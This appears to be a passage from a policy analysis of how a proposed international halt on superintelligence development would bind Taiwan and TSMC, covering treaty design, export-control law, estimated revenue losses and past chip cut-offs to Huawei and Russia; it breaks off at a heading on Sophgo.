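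The equipment clause would require the Council to approve each transfer of AI chipmaking equipment, even from one member to another. Scher and colleagues treat machines more strictly than chips because a chip lasts a few years, whereas a factory can go on producing for decades after its owner leaves the treaty. China could block TSMC's purchases of Dutch, American and Japanese machines by withholding its consent. It could also block the shipment of tools to Arizona, and so decide how quickly production left Taiwan.

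The clause on other chips is broad because the draft counts everything at 28nm or newer as "advanced". The 28nm process dates from about 2011, and chips made with it or newer processes bring in roughly nine-tenths of TSMC's wafer revenue. The clause has no presumption for or against approval, so its effect on Taiwan would depend on how freely the agency authorised ordinary phone and car chips for non-members.

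Two later articles would affect TSMC as much as Article VI does. Article VIII restricts research that advances the fabrication of AI-relevant chips and the design of faster or more efficient ones. TSMC spends more than $7 billion a year on research, and its customers pay high prices for each new node. If no newer node appeared for a decade, Samsung and Intel would have time to match TSMC's best. It is unclear whether they would be allowed to, because the draft does not specify whether copying an existing process counts as an advance.

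Under Article XV, a member that withdraws must give a year's notice and then send its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to places the Council approves, or make them permanently inoperable. Most countries would lose some data centres this way, but Taiwan would lose TSMC's factories. The rule makes sense for the other members, who would not want the world's largest source of AI chips to leave the treaty with its factories intact, but it would make joining practically irreversible for Taiwan.

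### What other proposals would ask

Most halt proposals would require less of chipmakers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the enforcement measures in eight of them. Six would track chip production, but only three would control exports of AI chips. Only the draft by Scher and colleagues and a 2025 proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues would cap production, and only the Scher draft would also control exports of other chips.

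Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes legal limits on the computation used to train and run AI systems. Security features built into the chips, like those in modern phones, would help enforce the limits. Like Scher and colleagues, Aguirre relies on the small number of hardware companies for enforcement, but in this proposal Nvidia and other designers would build in the controls, TSMC would manufacture the chips, and somebody would track the output. Koopmanschap and Barten found that it includes no export controls or production caps. Taiwan could keep selling to everyone, provided that the chips enforced the limits wherever they went. This would cost TSMC far less, but it depends on security features that a determined government can't remove. Scher and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough and cite an estimate of two to five years to develop ones that are.

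*A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would prohibit superintelligence for 20 years and leave chip factories almost untouched. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, its measures apply to the people who own and use chips: a register of chip locations, licences for developers, identity checks on cloud customers, and approval before large training runs. They do not include production tracking or export controls. Taiwan would mainly have to regulate its own data centres and help fill in the register. A government that refused to join could keep buying chips, so the plan does not use Taiwan's position as leverage.

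Halt-conditioned supply is therefore one design among several, and its advocates choose it because it would limit the search for hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: stopping misuse of monitored chips, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden ones. They expect the third to fail first, because small data centres look like ordinary buildings. Of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to an owning company, and hundreds of thousands to millions had no known owner. If Taiwan and the other producers kept every new chip under control, inspectors would have to search for hidden stock only once, when the agreement began.

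Koopmanschap and Barten judge that existing methods are enough to control new chips. They argue that, in the worst case, the members could halt production because so few factories and suppliers exist. They say they assess only technical feasibility and leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which are the main problems for Taiwan. A few factories are easy to shut down only if the government that controls them agrees or others can force it to. Koopmanschap and Barten show that a halt would work once ordered, but not that Taipei would order it.

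### With China inside the halt or outside it

In the joint halt that Scher and colleagues propose, China would have no reason to punish Taiwan for withholding chips. The difficulty would come from the inspections. Beijing would help to appoint the agency's head, approve its budget, set any production quota and decide on short-notice "challenge" inspections. Each member could face up to 20 of these a year and would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours. Members could approve or reject individual inspectors, so if Taiwan had a member's rights, it could potentially keep Chinese officials out of TSMC's plants.

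Taiwan would have no vote on the Council. Scher and colleagues would let the Council invite other parties to its discussions, and they expect it might later admit states with special leverage over AI development. Taiwan has more of this leverage than almost anyone, but China would have to approve any new member, and it opposes Taiwan joining bodies made up of states.

The draft also authorises "protective actions" against anyone who appears to be developing superintelligence, including military strikes on AI hardware as a last resort. Article XII forbids governments from using these as a pretext for taking territory, and prohibits annexation and permanent occupation. This wording protects Taiwan less than other places, because the Chinese government holds that the island is already part of China and would deny that an occupation was an annexation. It could also accuse Taiwan of running a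 secret data centre and present the dispute as a treaty matter. If China then acted, the United States could find the action unjustified in the Council's review, but the Council could do nothing about it without China's agreement.

Under a coalition-first halt, China would have no seat on the governing body and no right to see TSMC's records, and Taiwan could probably sit with the other members as an equal. But Taipei would have to deny AI chips and chipmaking tools to China, and if the members copied Article VI, nearly every other modern chip sold there would need the agency's authorisation. TSMC's factory in Nanjing, China, makes 16nm and 28nm chips and could hardly get new equipment under those rules. China would then have a direct grievance against Taiwan in addition to its territorial claim.

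Scher and colleagues do not think a halt can last without China. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A chip embargo would lengthen that period, but China would keep its installed chips and its own production. By their reasoning, a coalition-first halt makes sense as a way to bring China into negotiations but would not be safe as a permanent arrangement. Taiwan would bear the greatest risk before China joined. Its partners would hope to keep that stage short, but its length would depend largely on Beijing.

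### The US-China dialogue

Washington and Beijing have begun to talk about AI, but they have not announced talks on a halt. At a summit in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up what the White House called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*). Trump and his officials use "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, so the dialogue covers ordinary AI too.

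By 11 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said that the two governments had established the dialogue and were still setting up the incident channel. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state agency Sputnik, quotes him directly. Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes. The governments left this out of their written statements, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes an account by the Chinese state agency Xinhua in which Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control. Bessent said in the same interview that the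 United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. VOA also reported that Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

Scher and colleagues propose six stages leading to their treaty, which can be used to measure this progress. The first includes a joint declaration by the two leaders on responsible AI and a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The second includes secure channels between officials, yearly confidential disclosures about powerful systems and advance notice of large training runs. Monitoring of chip production comes up for negotiation only in the third. The incident channel is a second-stage measure, and the understanding on military decisions resembles part of the first stage. None of the announced measures limits chips, training or research, or gives inspectors a role in Taiwan.

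Taiwan is not part of this dialogue, although its factories would be among the first subjects of any serious negotiation on chips. The Taiwanese Cabinet's 2026 statements about TSMC dealt with where the company would make its best chips. They leave open whether Taipei would accept a limit on how many TSMC makes or a ban on selling them to certain countries.

### How Taiwan could be bound

Most security treaties are open only to states. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan accept inspections like those at its nuclear plants and declare itself bound by the agreement's principles. The government in Taipei ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 1970, while it still held China's seat at the United Nations, although Scher and colleagues describe Taiwan as outside the treaty. The nuclear inspections therefore rest on a commitment Taipei made before it lost that seat. A new AI treaty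 would have no such commitment behind it.

A bare declaration would also fit badly with the draft's rules. Article I allows only members to operate AI chip factories of concern, and Article VI requires members to presume against sending chipmaking equipment to non-members. Read literally, these clauses would cut TSMC off from ASML even if Taiwan met all the treaty's requirements. China might instead argue that the treaty covers Taiwan as part of China's territory and makes Beijing responsible for compliance there. The negotiators would need a clause that gave Taiwan the rights and duties of a member without calling it a state.

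The World Trade Organization's founding agreement admits any "separate customs territory" with full control over its foreign trade. Taiwan joined on 1 January 2002 as the Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu, three weeks after China. It takes part in decisions and has brought cases against Canada, India and the European Union in its own right. The same formula would suit Article VI of the draft halt agreement well, because that article mostly concerns exports, which Taiwan's customs service controls. It would fit the research ban and data centre inspections less well.

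Fisheries agreements go further, since they also regulate conduct. The convention that manages tuna in the western and central Pacific lets a "fishing entity" agree in writing to be bound by it. Taiwan did so and takes part in the decisions of the convention's commission under the name Chinese Taipei. China is also a member. Disputes that involve Taiwan go to arbitration, because the courts that serve states are closed to it. An AI treaty could similarly create a "chip-producing entity" with its own signature page and a right to arbitration.

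Both precedents needed Beijing's acceptance, and both gave Taiwan membership that China can't easily revoke. Taiwan had a weaker status at the World Health Organization, where it attended the annual assembly as an observer from 2009 to 2016, by invitation each year. The invitations stopped after Taiwanese voters elected a government that Beijing disliked. If Taiwan's place in a halt agreement depended on yearly consent, China could threaten to end the arrangement, and with it TSMC's access to equipment.

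China would have no say in whether Taiwan joined a coalition-first halt. The United States and Taiwan already conclude agreements through the offices that serve them as embassies, and other members could do the same. Taiwan's legislature could then write the terms into domestic law. It passed such a law in March 2009 for the two main United Nations covenants on human rights, and the law took effect that December although the UN had rejected Taiwan's ratification in June. A similar law for the halt would bind TSMC whatever the status of the treaty. Taiwan could impose some of the duties under its existing export law.

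A halt agreement could also conflict with World Trade Organization rules, which generally forbid members to ban exports to one another but make an exception for essential security interests. If Taiwan stopped selling advanced chips to China, Beijing could bring a complaint, and a panel would have to decide whether the danger from superintelligence was an "emergency in international relations". The practical risk is small, because a losing government can block a ruling by appealing to the organisation's appeals court, which has not functioned since December 2019.

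### What Taiwan would lose

The best starting point for estimating the cost of a halt is TSMC's revenue from AI accelerators. The company told investors in January 2026 that these chips made up a high-teens percentage of its 2025 revenue. At 18% of $122 billion, that is about $22 billion. This estimate leaves out the rest of TSMC's high-performance computing category, which includes ordinary server and computer processors that a halt need not affect.

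TSMC, which classifies customers by where they are headquartered, earned about three-quarters of its 2025 revenue from North American companies. Chinese companies accounted for 7% to 9% in each quarter, down from about 20% in 2019. Taiwan would therefore be extremely unlikely to join a halt that the United States had not joined, because it would be embargoing both its protector and the customers who provide most of TSMC's revenue.

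Taiwan's exports are just as lopsided. It exported about $640 billion of goods in 2025, roughly a third more than in 2024. About 31% went to the United States and 27% to China and Hong Kong. Electronic components, mostly chips, were about 35% of the total. Computers and related equipment, including the servers that hold AI accelerators, were an even larger share. Export figures overstate what Taiwan earns from servers, because each server contains expensive imported memory and the assemblers' margins are thin.

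For TSMC, the gap between sales and contribution to GDP is much smaller. Operating profit was about half of its revenue in 2025, depreciation nearly a fifth, and pay perhaps a tenth. Together these come to about 80% of revenue, or nearly $100 billion, which is around a tenth of Taiwan's GDP of roughly $900 billion. The rest of the chip industry adds several percentage points.

A coalition-first halt would cost TSMC at most its Chinese customers. They account for 8% of its revenue, or about $13 billion a year at the mid-2026 sales rate. Most of that comes from chips for phones, cars and other ordinary products, because American rules already prevent TSMC from making powerful AI chips for Chinese companies. A ban on AI chips alone would cost TSMC very little more. The $13 billion is at risk only if the members also refuse to supply China with chips at 28nm or newer.

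The wider rule would hurt other Taiwanese firms too. MediaTek, which designs phone processors, sells many of them to Chinese brands such as Xiaomi and Oppo. Apple's suppliers assemble many of its phones in China, so even an American company's chips would need the agency's authorisation to enter China. If the agency refused permission for assembly work, the damage could spread to much of the roughly $170 billion Taiwan sells to China and Hong Kong each year. Members would have strong reasons to allow such shipments, since their own consumers buy the phones.

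A production limit would affect a different part of TSMC's business, its revenue from AI accelerators. In January 2026 TSMC forecast that this revenue would grow at an average annual rate in the mid-to-high fifties, in percent, between 2024 and 2029. At 55% a year, it would rise from $22 billion in 2025 to about $34 billion in 2026 and $127 billion in 2029. If a limit began in 2027, the Council could freeze output at the 2026 level or follow the draft's wording, which would allow the replacement of old chips and "modest expansion".

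The second option is stricter, despite sounding generous, because the world's stock of AI chips is so new. If the Epoch AI trend holds, the stock will reach about 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, with about 35 million of them made that year. Replacing a fifth of the stock each year would take 10 million, and expanding it by 10% would take another 5 million. The permitted total of 15 million is 43% of 2026 production and would bring TSMC about $15 billion a year at constant prices.

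| TSMC revenue, in billions of dollars | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast from AI accelerators, no limit | 53 | 82 | 127 | 262 |
| Loss if output stays at the 2026 level | 19 | 48 | 93 | 160 |
| Loss if output covers replacement and 10% expansion | 38 | 67 | 112 | 217 |
| Loss of all Chinese customers, at the mid-2026 rate | 13 | 13 | 13 | 39 |

Over three years, the production limit would cost TSMC four to six times as much as losing its Chinese orders. The forecast is the least reliable number in this comparison, because it assumes that the AI boom continues and comes from a company with an interest in optimism. TSMC could also sell some of the freed capacity to makers of phones and ordinary processors, who have been competing with AI companies for wafers. If it recovered half the lost revenue, the limit would still cost at least twice as much as losing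 the Chinese orders. If AI investment were going to collapse anyway, losing the Chinese customers would cost more than the limit.

The stricter limit would reduce Taiwan's income by about $30 billion in its first year, a little over 3% of GDP. Losing the Chinese customers would cost about 1% of GDP. These figures leave out the server assemblers and the effect on share prices, which matter to many Taiwanese households and pension funds. They also treat the limit as a sudden event, although it would affect TSMC before 2027. The company planned to invest between $52 billion and $56 billion in 2026, much of it in capacity for AI chips, and under a limit it would keep paying for factories it couldn't fill.

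The two designs therefore expose Taiwan to different losses. In a coalition-first halt without a production limit, the commercial cost is modest and the danger comes from China's reaction. A joint halt removes much of that danger, but lets Washington and Beijing shrink Taiwan's most important industry without giving Taiwan a vote. A coalition-first halt could also include a production limit, which would expose Taiwan to both a smaller chip industry and the danger from China's reaction.

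Compensation could change how Taipei weighs an agreement. Scher and colleagues discuss paying people who hand over their chips, and even subsidising their electricity, but they don't propose anything similar for a chipmaker with idle factories. Under their draft, the Council's members pay for the agency. Replacing TSMC's lost revenue in the first year of the stricter limit would cost more than 50 times the regular budget of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

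## Legal texts: Taiwan's export controls and the 2025 listing of Huawei and SMIC

If Taiwan agreed to a halt, its officials would need legal grounds to refuse a shipment, and its customs officers would need a list to check it against. Taiwan designed its current export controls to keep weapons-related goods from a few countries and several thousand named organisations. These controls let the government act quickly against a particular buyer, but none of them depends on what the buyer's country does about AI.

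### The permit system

The Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Foreign Trade Act* (2019) allows free trade unless the government has a reason to restrict it, such as national defence, health or a treaty. Article 13 sets stricter rules for strategic high-tech commodities (SHTC), Taiwan's category for sensitive goods, many of which have both civilian and military uses. Nobody may export them without a permit, and exporters must truthfully declare who will use the goods and for what. The Act lets the ministry decide which goods and destinations are covered and publish them in the government gazette, so officials can add a product or a country without a vote in the legislature.

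The list of dual-use goods has ten categories, including nuclear materials and electronics, according to IEA's *Strategic High-tech Commodities*. The ministry keeps adding controlled goods. In February 2026 it added advanced 3D printing, quantum computing and the technology for making gate-all-around transistors, the type TSMC uses at 2nm, UDN reported.

The International Trade Administration, an agency of the ministry, issues the permits. Under the ministry's *Regulations Governing the Export and Import of Strategic High-tech Commodities* (2023), an exporter submits the transaction papers with either an end-use certificate from the buyer's government or a written assurance from the buyer. A permit normally lasts six months and can cover several shipments. Companies with an approved compliance programme can get a three-year permit covering many countries and customers, and must send the agency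 a review of their controls every March. For sales to the United States or Japan, the agency can exempt these companies from the permit requirement, provided the buyer isn't on Taiwan's entity list.

The penalty for exporting without permission depends on where the goods go. The highest fine in each row of the table is NT$3 million, a little under $100,000.

| Offence under the Foreign Trade Act | Penalty |
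|---|---|
| Sending controlled goods to a restricted area without a permit (Articles 27 and 27-1) | Up to five years in prison, a fine of up to NT$3 million, or both; the exporter also loses its trading rights for a month to a year, or its registration |
| Sending controlled goods anywhere else without a permit (Article 27-2) | A fine of NT$60,000 to NT$3 million, suspension for a month to a year, or loss of registration; no prison |
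| Breaking a government ban on trade with a particular country (Article 28) | A warning, a fine of NT$60,000 to NT$3 million, or suspension; loss of registration in serious cases; no prison |

The fine is trivial for a company the size of TSMC, but losing the right to export for a year would be ruinous. Suspension is less of a threat to small trading companies that smuggle servers, because their owners can set up another company.

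### The June 2025 listing

Taiwan's entity list names buyers in any country. On 10 June 2025 the International Trade Administration added 601 organisations to it, including Huawei and its chipmaker, SMIC. Some of their subsidiaries were also on the list, according to *Taiwan moves to restrict China tech* (Nusca, 2025). The agency confirmed the additions on 15 June, after Bloomberg reported them. The additions brought the list to 10,844 organisations and individuals, according to *Taiwan adds Huawei, SMIC to export control list* (Focus Taiwan, 2025).

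Officials gave arms proliferation and national security as their reasons. The new names came from Russia, Pakistan, Iran and Myanmar as well as China, and the agency described them all as "involved in arms proliferation activities", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Taiwan Adds Huawei, SMIC, Hundreds More to Its Entity List*. The agency's published reasons did not mention AI, although Bloomberg's report presented the listing of Huawei and SMIC as a way to hold back their AI chips. The agency chose the names through regular meetings with other government departments. WorldECR's *Taiwan adds China's Huawei and SMIC to its export control list* (2025) notes that the updates drew mainly on the sanctions and control lists of the United Nations Security Council and "friendly countries".

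A Taiwanese company can still supply a listed buyer if it first gets an SHTC permit, but customs will hold the goods if it has none. Accounts differ on which goods need a permit. MLex's *Taiwan includes Huawei, SMIC on strategic high-tech export-control list* (2025) summarises the official statement as requiring permits for controlled items, whereas Focus Taiwan reported that the requirement applied to any product. Advanced AI chips were not on Taiwan's list of controlled goods, so the listing would cover them only if Focus Taiwan's account is right. That account seems more likely, since controlled goods already needed permits and the listing would otherwise have added little.

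Taiwanese companies expected the listing to change very little. Most companies contacted by the *Economic Daily News*, a Taiwanese business newspaper, declined to comment and pointed out that they had already reduced or ended their dealings with Huawei after the United States listed it, according to TrendForce's *Taiwan Adds Huawei and SMIC to Export Control List* (2025). The newspaper expected some Taiwanese makers of phones and network equipment to gain from Huawei's difficulties.

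The listing probably mattered more to smaller suppliers. Nusca recalls press reports from 2023 that several Taiwanese companies were helping Huawei build chip factories in China. Any equipment they shipped would now need a permit, but much of the work of building a factory is engineering, which Taiwan's law covers less clearly. Lin Ching-fu, a law professor at National Tsing Hua University, told legislators in November 2026 that the Foreign Trade Act does not expressly cover software and technology that cross the border without a physical shipment. Officials control these transfers through lists agreed with other countries, and Lin warned that this might exceed their powers under the Act, UDN reported.

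### An independent decision or alignment with Washington

The listing could be evidence that Taiwan is willing to cut off Chinese chip companies on its own initiative, or only that it follows the United States. The United States had put Huawei on its Entity List in May 2019, six years before Taiwan acted, and SMIC in December 2020, four and a half years before.

The delay is the best evidence that Taipei makes its own decisions. If officials had copied the American list automatically, Huawei would have appeared on Taiwan's list in 2019. Gaps remained even after the 2025 update. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings* (2026) quotes a Taiwan-based researcher who advised the government to review the names Washington had listed before 2022, but not to adopt every American designation automatically. Officials also remove names, deleting seven in another update that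 added 279, according to WorldECR's *Taiwan adds 279 entities to export control list targeting arms proliferation*.

The sources of the names and the timing both suggest that Taiwan was aligning with Washington. The trade agency openly uses allies' lists. About a month before the listing, Taiwan also told the US Bureau of Industry and Security in public comments that it planned to strengthen its semiconductor controls and was "willing" to work more closely with Washington, Export Compliance Daily reported. Listing a large Chinese chip company before Washington did would be a clear sign of independence, but Washington had already listed both Huawei and SMIC.

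So alignment with Washington better explains the choice of Huawei and SMIC, though Taipei seems to have chosen the timing. In a halt led by the United States, Taiwan would therefore probably list the buyers Washington wanted listed. The 2025 listing provides almost no evidence on whether Taiwan would list a buyer that Washington wanted to keep supplying. Officials added 601 names in one update without asking the legislature, which shows how fast the existing law can work.

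### Why exporting AI chips to China was not a crime

A buyer in China could still avoid the entity list by using a company that wasn't on it, and Taiwan's general controls on exports to China did not cover AI chips. They treat China as a restricted area only for 12 kinds of chipmaking equipment, such as lithography machines, etchers and ion implanters. Sending chips or the materials for making them to China without permission therefore carries no criminal penalty, as Taiwan's Public Television Service explained in November 2026.

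This gap was deliberate. In 2012 the ministry classed China as a restricted area along with Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Cuba, Sudan and Syria. It then proposed to take China off the list except for wafer-processing machines, according to *China to be removed from high-tech trade watch list* (2012). The present rule covers the same machines. William Liu, head of the trade agency, told legislators in June 2026 that the restrictions on the 12 items were meant to protect Taiwanese industry's competitive advantage.

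At the same meeting, according to UDN's *AI晶片輸中管制加嚴*, Chung Chia-pin, a legislator from the governing Democratic Progressive Party, said that Taiwanese companies sent chips to China for assembly into products that were then sold in the United States, but did not want China to learn how to make advanced wafers. A rule that blocked exports of the machines but allowed exports of the chips suited these companies. The rule made much less sense once the US government had decided that the chips themselves were dangerous.

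Because Taiwan lacked a suitable export offence, prosecutors had to use other laws, though officials could warn sellers that they might be breaking American rules. In Taiwan's first case against suspected AI chip smugglers, in May 2026, prosecutors relied on document forgery, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan seeks to detain three in Nvidia chip smuggling crackdown*. That charge depends on false papers, so prosecutors would have had a much weaker case against an exporter who declared the goods and their destination honestly.

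### The October 2026 plan

The government took several months to turn its concern about smuggling into a plan. By early June it was considering much stricter controls on AI chip sales to China, according to a Bloomberg report carried by the Taipei Times, *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026). The controls would apply to chips above a set level of computing power. The ministry responded on the evening of 9 June and published an updated entity list at the same time, the Taiwanese site TechNews reported.

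In an interview on 12 October, the economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said the ministry would add AI servers and cutting-edge chips to its list of controlled goods, and that sending them to China would then be a crime under the Foreign Trade Act. He linked the plan to commitments in Taiwan's 2026 trade agreement with the United States but declined to give a date, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China*.

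Taiwan had not adopted the plan by mid-November. On 2 November the ministry told legislators that it was still studying the details. Kung had earlier explained that the work was slow because the National Science and Technology Council must decide which chips to control, the customs service must enforce the rule, and national security officials must agree.

According to the ministry's November report, Taiwan has promised to keep advanced chips, chipmaking equipment, machine tools and advanced computing products from reaching North Korea, Iran, Russia and China. It also promised to create controls for national security as well as non-proliferation, and to extend them to intangible technology. Officials told UDN that advanced chips and computing products would come first, with machine tools apparently left for a later round.

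Taiwan has also agreed to align its rules with the American foreign direct product rule. Chuang (2026), in *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment*, describes this as a way to stop Taiwan from becoming a loophole for restricted goods. Officials have not yet explained whether Taiwan would enforce the American rule at its ports or make its own rule for goods produced abroad.

Chung and other legislators from the governing party have proposed a tougher law. It would write the control on chips into the Act and punish unauthorised exports to China with up to ten years in prison and a possible fine of NT$5 million to NT$10 million. The same penalties would apply to anyone who sent the goods to China through another country, and the state would confiscate the proceeds, according to UDN. The ministry has said it respects the proposal, but it would prefer to use its existing power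 under Article 13.

At the hearing on 2 November, Lin argued that the existing power was enough. Article 13 already lets the ministry restrict chip exports to China, he said, so it could publish a wider list. He pointed out that Taiwan's list has no equivalent of 3A090, the American code for advanced AI chips. He also thought the fines were much too small to deter anyone, and cited an American case in which the buyer ordered about $2.5 billion of servers.

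Several lawyers at the hearing also preferred ministry notices, which officials can change more easily than a statute. They worried most about exporters whose customers resell goods without telling them, and wanted the law to treat these exporters differently from those who knew about the resale. One added that small Taiwanese companies have no practical way to track a chip through a series of foreign buyers. TSMC sent three representatives to the hearing, but none spoke, UDN reported.

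New penalties would still leave ways around the controls. Liu Meng-chun, an economist at the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research in Taipei, told UDN that enforcement would fall short however the law was worded. The ministry told legislators that advanced chips are small, valuable and hard to intercept, and that a company in a restricted country can rent computing power from a data centre abroad without importing any chips.

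### An order from a country outside the halt

The October plan targets a few named countries, mainly China, but a halt might require Taiwan to refuse customers in countries it has no dispute with. Suppose Taiwan has joined a halt regime but has not yet changed its laws. A cloud company in a country that refused to join orders 139 racks of Nvidia accelerators, or about 10,000 chips. At perhaps $3 million a rack, the order is worth about $420 million. The company has no Chinese owners or customers, is on no government's entity list, and says openly that it wants the chips to train a model larger than the halt allows.

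The cloud company would buy from an American seller, and a Taiwanese manufacturer would assemble the racks for that seller. The American company that placed the order would apply for any American licence the sale needed, according to the ministry's explanation in UDN's *美國BIS對超級智慧晶片、伺服器遠端存取出口管制升級 經濟部說話了* (2026).

American law would stop the order only if the buyer were in certain countries. The rule that Washington released on 16 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and to data centres in third countries that sell computing power to Chinese customers. Analysts quoted by UDN said that large American cloud companies building in South-East Asia would be exempt. The seller needs no licence if the buyer's country is not one of the five and Washington has not restricted it under an earlier rule. The rule is meant to stop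 China getting chips or computing power through third countries, and does not cover a government's refusal to join a halt.

Taiwan's list has no entry equivalent to 3A090, so the accelerators themselves may not need an SHTC permit. A complete rack might still fall under an older entry for high-performance computers, so suppose the assembler applies for a permit. It submits the contract and the buyer's written assurance, which truthfully describes a commercial data centre for training AI models. The buyer is not on the entity list, and its country is not a restricted area. An official who disliked the sale could delay the application, but no published rule would support a refusal. The agency issues the permit, and customs releases the racks.

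Nobody in Taiwan has broken the law, even if the buyer starts its forbidden training run the next day. If the assembler had needed a permit and shipped the racks without one, it could have been fined at most about 0.02% of the order's value and barred from exporting for up to a year. If it had assembled the racks at a factory abroad, Taiwanese officials might have seen only a shipment of parts to that factory and might not have learned where the finished machines were going.

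### The changes that halt-conditioned supply would need

Officials could stop this buyer by adding it to the entity list, but it could order again through a new company. Making supply conditional on a halt requires a rule that covers the buyer's whole country. According to Global Sanctions, Taiwan already has a similar rule for Russia and Belarus, with a separate list of high-tech goods and a fine of NT$1 million for a first offence. For a halt, the government would have to choose between two parts of the Foreign Trade Act.

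Under Article 13 of the Foreign Trade Act, the ministry could put AI accelerators on the list of controlled goods and name every non-member of the halt as a restricted area for them, just as it names China for the 12 kinds of equipment. It could do this without a vote, and anyone who shipped the chips without a permit could go to prison. The legal ground is plausible because one stated purpose of the article is to implement "international cooperation and agreements". The word "cooperation" helps, since Taiwan may not be able to sign the treaty. A company that lost a large order could still argue that the ministry was using a power over sensitive goods to embargo friendly countries. An amendment naming the halt as a ground for refusing a permit would be much safer.

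Articles 5 and 6 cover trade bans on particular countries. Article 5 requires a national security reason and the Cabinet's approval. Article 6 allows the ministry to suspend exports where a treaty, an agreement or "international cooperation" requires it. Unlike most of the article's other grounds, this one does not depend on harm to Taiwan's own economy. The government must send a measure under either article to the legislature for ratification within a month of publishing it, so it could act first and seek consent afterwards. Breaking these bans is never a crime under the Act, so they carry weaker penalties than an Article 13 notice.

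| Change | How Taiwan could make it | Vote in the legislature |
|---|---|---|
| Control AI accelerators and servers above a set performance | Ministry notice under Article 13 | No |
| Restrict sales to all non-members | Notice under Article 13, or a ban under Article 5 or 6 | Only for a ban under Article 5 or 6 |
| Name the halt as a ground for refusal | Amendment to the Act | Yes |
| Require proof of membership, and exclude non-members from three-year permits | New ministry regulations | No |
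| Cover servers assembled abroad and rented computing power | Probably an amendment to the Act | Yes |
| Set fines in proportion to the order | Amendment to the Act | Yes |

The legislature would probably have a say in any case. Under Article 7, a trade agreement that requires a change in the law takes effect only after legislators make the change. Other trade agreements also go to the legislature if they exceed the signing agency's discretion. The president's party has lacked a majority there since 2024. The largest opposition party, the Kuomintang, has proposed a bill to forbid companies to take the most advanced chip technology abroad without the legislature's consent. Kung objected that companies might respond by moving their research abroad, according to UDN. The bill suggests that opposition legislators are willing to restrict the industry to keep it in Taiwan, though they might be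 less willing to restrict its sales for the sake of a halt.

Taiwan would have less legal work to do if China were the main government that had not joined the halt. Once the October plan takes effect, AI chips will be on Taiwan's control list, and sending them to China without a permit will be punishable by prison. Taiwan would then need a policy of refusing those permits, and notices covering any other countries that had not joined.

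## Past cut-offs: what Taiwan and TSMC did when supply had to stop

Between 2020 and 2026 there were six attempts to stop chips or servers from Taiwan reaching a particular buyer or country. The US government started three of them. They are better evidence than any statute of how halt-conditioned supply would work, because in most of them a seller gave up orders or a buyer looked for a way around the rules.

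### Huawei, 2020

Huawei was TSMC's second-largest customer in 2019, after Apple, and brought in about 14% of its revenue. When Washington extended the foreign direct product rule to Huawei's chip designs on 15 May 2020, it gave foundries 120 days to finish and ship wafers already in production. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told investors in July that the company had accepted no new Huawei orders since the day of the announcement. TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei in mid-September.

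TSMC's total revenue rose despite the loss, from $12.1 billion in the third quarter of 2020 to $12.7 billion in the fourth, because other customers wanted the capacity. Over the same period, its revenue from Chinese customers fell from about $2.7 billion (22% of the total) to about $0.8 billion (6%). Huawei's revenue, however, fell by 29% in 2021, largely because it could no longer get chips for its phones.

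Huawei used the 120 days to build a stockpile. More than three years later, the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a new Huawei laptop and found a 5nm processor that TSMC had made in 2020. The draft halt agreement by Scher and colleagues gives chip factories no grace period. Huawei's stockpile is a fairly good argument for that rule, though it looks harsh on TSMC.

Taiwan's government did not order TSMC to stop supplying Huawei in 2020, and it added Huawei to its own entity list only in June 2025. TSMC has never openly resumed supplying Huawei.

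### Russia, 2022

Taiwan's government moved much faster when Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The United States announced new export controls that day, including a direct product rule for Russia. The next day, Taiwan's premier, Su Tseng-chang, said Taiwan would join the sanctions. TSMC promised to comply with the new rules, and the *Washington Post* reported that the company had suspended sales to Russia and to third parties known to supply Russia. Taipei published its own list of 57 controlled items on 6 April, so TSMC had apparently stopped before Taiwanese law required it to.

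From June 2022 the ministry's limits covered even processors running at 25 megahertz, slower than those in many desktop computers of the early 1990s. Russian designers such as Baikal Electronics and MCST lost the foundry that made their best processors.

All this cost Taiwan very little. It exported about $1.3 billion of goods to Russia in 2021, or 0.3% of its exports, and TSMC's Russian customers were tiny. The government was less strict about trade that Taiwanese industry needed, and did not ban private companies from importing Russian naphtha, a raw material for plastics. In the first half of 2025 they bought about $1.3 billion of it, which made Taiwan the world's largest buyer, according to the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, a research group based in Finland.

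The controls on Russia are still in place, but investigators have repeatedly found Taiwanese components in Russian missiles and drones. These were usually ordinary chips that traders in China, Hong Kong or Turkey had resold. Distributors handle millions of such chips, and nobody tracks each one. AI accelerators are far fewer and far more expensive, so a halt on supplying them should be easier to enforce than the Russia controls have been.

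### Sophgo, 2024

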